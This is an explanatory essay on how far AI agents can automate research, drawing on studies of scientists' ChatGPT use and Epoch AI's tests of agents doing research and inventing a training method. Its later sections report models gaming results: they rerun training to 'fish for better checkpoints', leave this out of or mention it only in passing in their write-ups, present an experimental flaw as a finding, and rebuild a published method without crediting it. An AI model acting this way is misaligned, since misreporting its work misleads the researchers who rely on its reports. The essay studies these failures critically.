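Academic scientists often accept an answer from ChatGPT without asking it for anything more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, in seven fields including computer science. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that they focused on answers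 where mistakes would be harder to spot. They may also have checked the other answers carefully outside ChatGPT, for instance against a textbook or the original data. But nearly half of the surveyed scientists struggled with checking, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

If nobody checks an AI model's research, it can report a flaw in its own experiment as a finding. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning a research project, and graded the output by the standards Epoch AI applies to its own staff. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

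A mistake like this is easy to miss in a summary. If a model gets 80% of questions right when it has room to answer, but 22% of its runs produce empty outputs that are marked wrong, its score falls to about 62%. A researcher who sees only that score might reasonably conclude that the model is weak and plan her next experiment around a weakness it doesn't have. She would quickly find the cause if she opened a few of the empty outputs.

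GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best in Epoch AI's tests, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or revised all of this work if a colleague had submitted it. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. So even an organisation sceptical of agents' judgment delegates a task once the output is good enough, and newer models will probably reach that standard on more tasks.

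### Choosing the problem

Scientists seem to delegate the choice of problem least, though many ask AI for advice on it. The researchers in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis, but they used Claude much less for those two tasks than for analysis. This low use, like planning's small share of agents' output at OpenAI, doesn't prove that AI has little influence. A scientist might get the idea for a project in one ten-minute conversation and then spend 50 sessions analysing the data.

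Developing research ideas with AI looks more common when we count people instead of sessions. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a web summary of the ChatGPT study, reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT for this purpose. A scientist needed to send only three such messages during the study to count, so the figure could be this high even if these messages make up little of scientists' total use.

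A classifier sorted those messages by what the scientist brought to the conversation:

| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had | About 36% |
| Supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to help with | About 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose a research question | About 23% |
| Something the classifier couldn't place | About 6% |

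In about 71% of the messages, the idea or question came from the scientist. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked the AI for proposals while exploring possible directions, but typically supplied the idea themselves once they were developing a specific question. The AI's proposals are still advice, because scientists are free to ignore them. But they affect the decision, since people can only choose among options they have thought of or read. The researchers had no data on which proposals became projects.

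If AI makes ideas easier to produce, choosing between them may become harder. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI raises the number of plausible ones from 20 to 200, its scientists have to reject 95% of them instead of half. They could spend more time choosing or let an AI system rank the ideas. Relying on the AI ranking would delegate much of the choice, even if a person approved the final ten.

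OpenAI said in its September report that people still make these choices, and Anthropic says that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals. Both companies have commercial reasons to present their agents as capable, so these admissions are fairly credible, but the companies also have a reason to reassure the public that people remain in charge.

This may be changing, judging by the interviews for OpenAI's November report. When the company asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Helping with an insight is different from deciding to spend months of computing power on it, and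 people tend to remember their own contributions better than those of others, including agents. Still, this is the clearest report so far of an agent contributing to the direction of a frontier model.

### Do people keep the judgments that matter most?

Anthropic considers the objection to its own evidence that if people still choose the problems, it might not matter much how many other decisions they hand over. On this view, choosing problems is the most important part of research, and without that ability Claude is a capable assistant that couldn't drive AI progress on its own.

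Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before. It also thinks taste may be an ordinary ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

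The second argument is arithmetic and depends on some generous assumptions. If setting a project's direction takes a researcher 2 hours of a 40-hour week and agents can do everything else, she could direct 20 projects in the time one used to take. But she would need 20 problems worth solving, computing power for all of them, and a way to judge 20 sets of results without spending more time on each. If checking each project's results also takes her 2 hours a week, she can direct only 10.

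The argument that most progress is incremental also leaves out some of the judgment that incremental work requires. To "see what breaks", someone has to decide whether a bad result comes from the idea, the code or the measurement, and GPT-6 Astra got this wrong in Epoch AI's pilot experiment. Small experiments cost little enough that agents can try many options, but a company can afford only a few of the largest training runs. Someone has to choose what goes into those runs without being able to try every alternative.

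Anthropic's study of scientists includes a rough estimate of how much the remaining steps matter. In its economic model, research output in statistics and computer science about doubles with AI's current abilities, but rises up to 15- or 16-fold if AI fully automates every step that isn't physical. Hermle, Jones, Althoff and their coauthors present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. If the model is roughly accurate, the objection is right for now, because the steps AI can't yet do well hold back most of the possible gain, but AI with better judgment would greatly increase research output.

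### Can agents find a new training method?

Epoch AI tested more directly whether agents can take research from an idea to a useful discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used for training and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

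Epoch AI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's and Fable 5's results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

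This result looks very different from the 97% in Anthropic's April project, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Two people had made only modest progress in a week on the problem given to the April agents, so many easy improvements may have remained. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong method that other researchers had already refined.

The comparison was also harder on AI than Anthropic's next-step test, because Epoch AI picked a project that had succeeded, whereas Anthropic picked moments when researchers had gone wrong. Many human attempts to improve post-training presumably fail and never become papers. If one project in ten produces something as good as SDPO, most human teams given this task would also have fallen well short. A fairer test would give several people the same problem, time and computing power as the agents. Owen and Bye's result also comes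 from a single problem, though they plan to expand the test.

The models' reports were as much of a problem as their ideas. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. According to the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. A researcher who delegated the whole project and read only the write-ups would probably have thought that both methods worked.

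Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could also test whether knowing the method was enough to succeed. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention that its method was based on existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In 2024 a researcher had asked Epoch AI what to conclude when an agent reports that a published method has failed. SDPO was known to work, so Fable 5.1 was wrong to abandon it; either its code had a mistake or it stopped too early. Deciding when to drop an idea is part of setting research direction, and researchers who leave that decision to an agent may never learn that an idea it dropped was good.

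Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. This weakens Anthropic's reply, since it suggests that agents can struggle with the supposedly automatable part of research too. It also weakens the objection, because choosing the problem isn't the only thing people still do better. Both sides have to allow for rapid change, though, since Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

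### What researchers expected in 2025

The current division of labor is close to what many AI researchers predicted. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for published work on AI that improves itself, so those who accepted had probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers.

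Seventeen of them described a similar path. AI would first speed up researchers' work, then handle parts of a project on its own while people still set the overall direction, and finally run complete research cycles. A year later, the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe the middle stage. The April project resembled the final stage, but only within a problem and scoring rubric that people supplied.

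Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate, though they disagreed about how much harder. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and described much of it as a huge search through the settings that affect a model. A PhD student thought that language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. The student added that most research ideas are mediocre while a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical. People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had more direct experience of recent progress, but they also had more reason to believe in what their employers were building.

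Two participants thought instead that AI would easily produce many ideas but would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. So far the evidence fits this view best. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Scientists in Google's survey already have more hypotheses than they can test.

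Another participant, a research scientist at a leading AI company, expected that once models can evaluate and rank their own answers, research would no longer have to wait for people to check the work. The training-method test suggests that models need more than this ability. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could apparently tell that their extra runs proved nothing, but someone who read only their reports would not have found that out.
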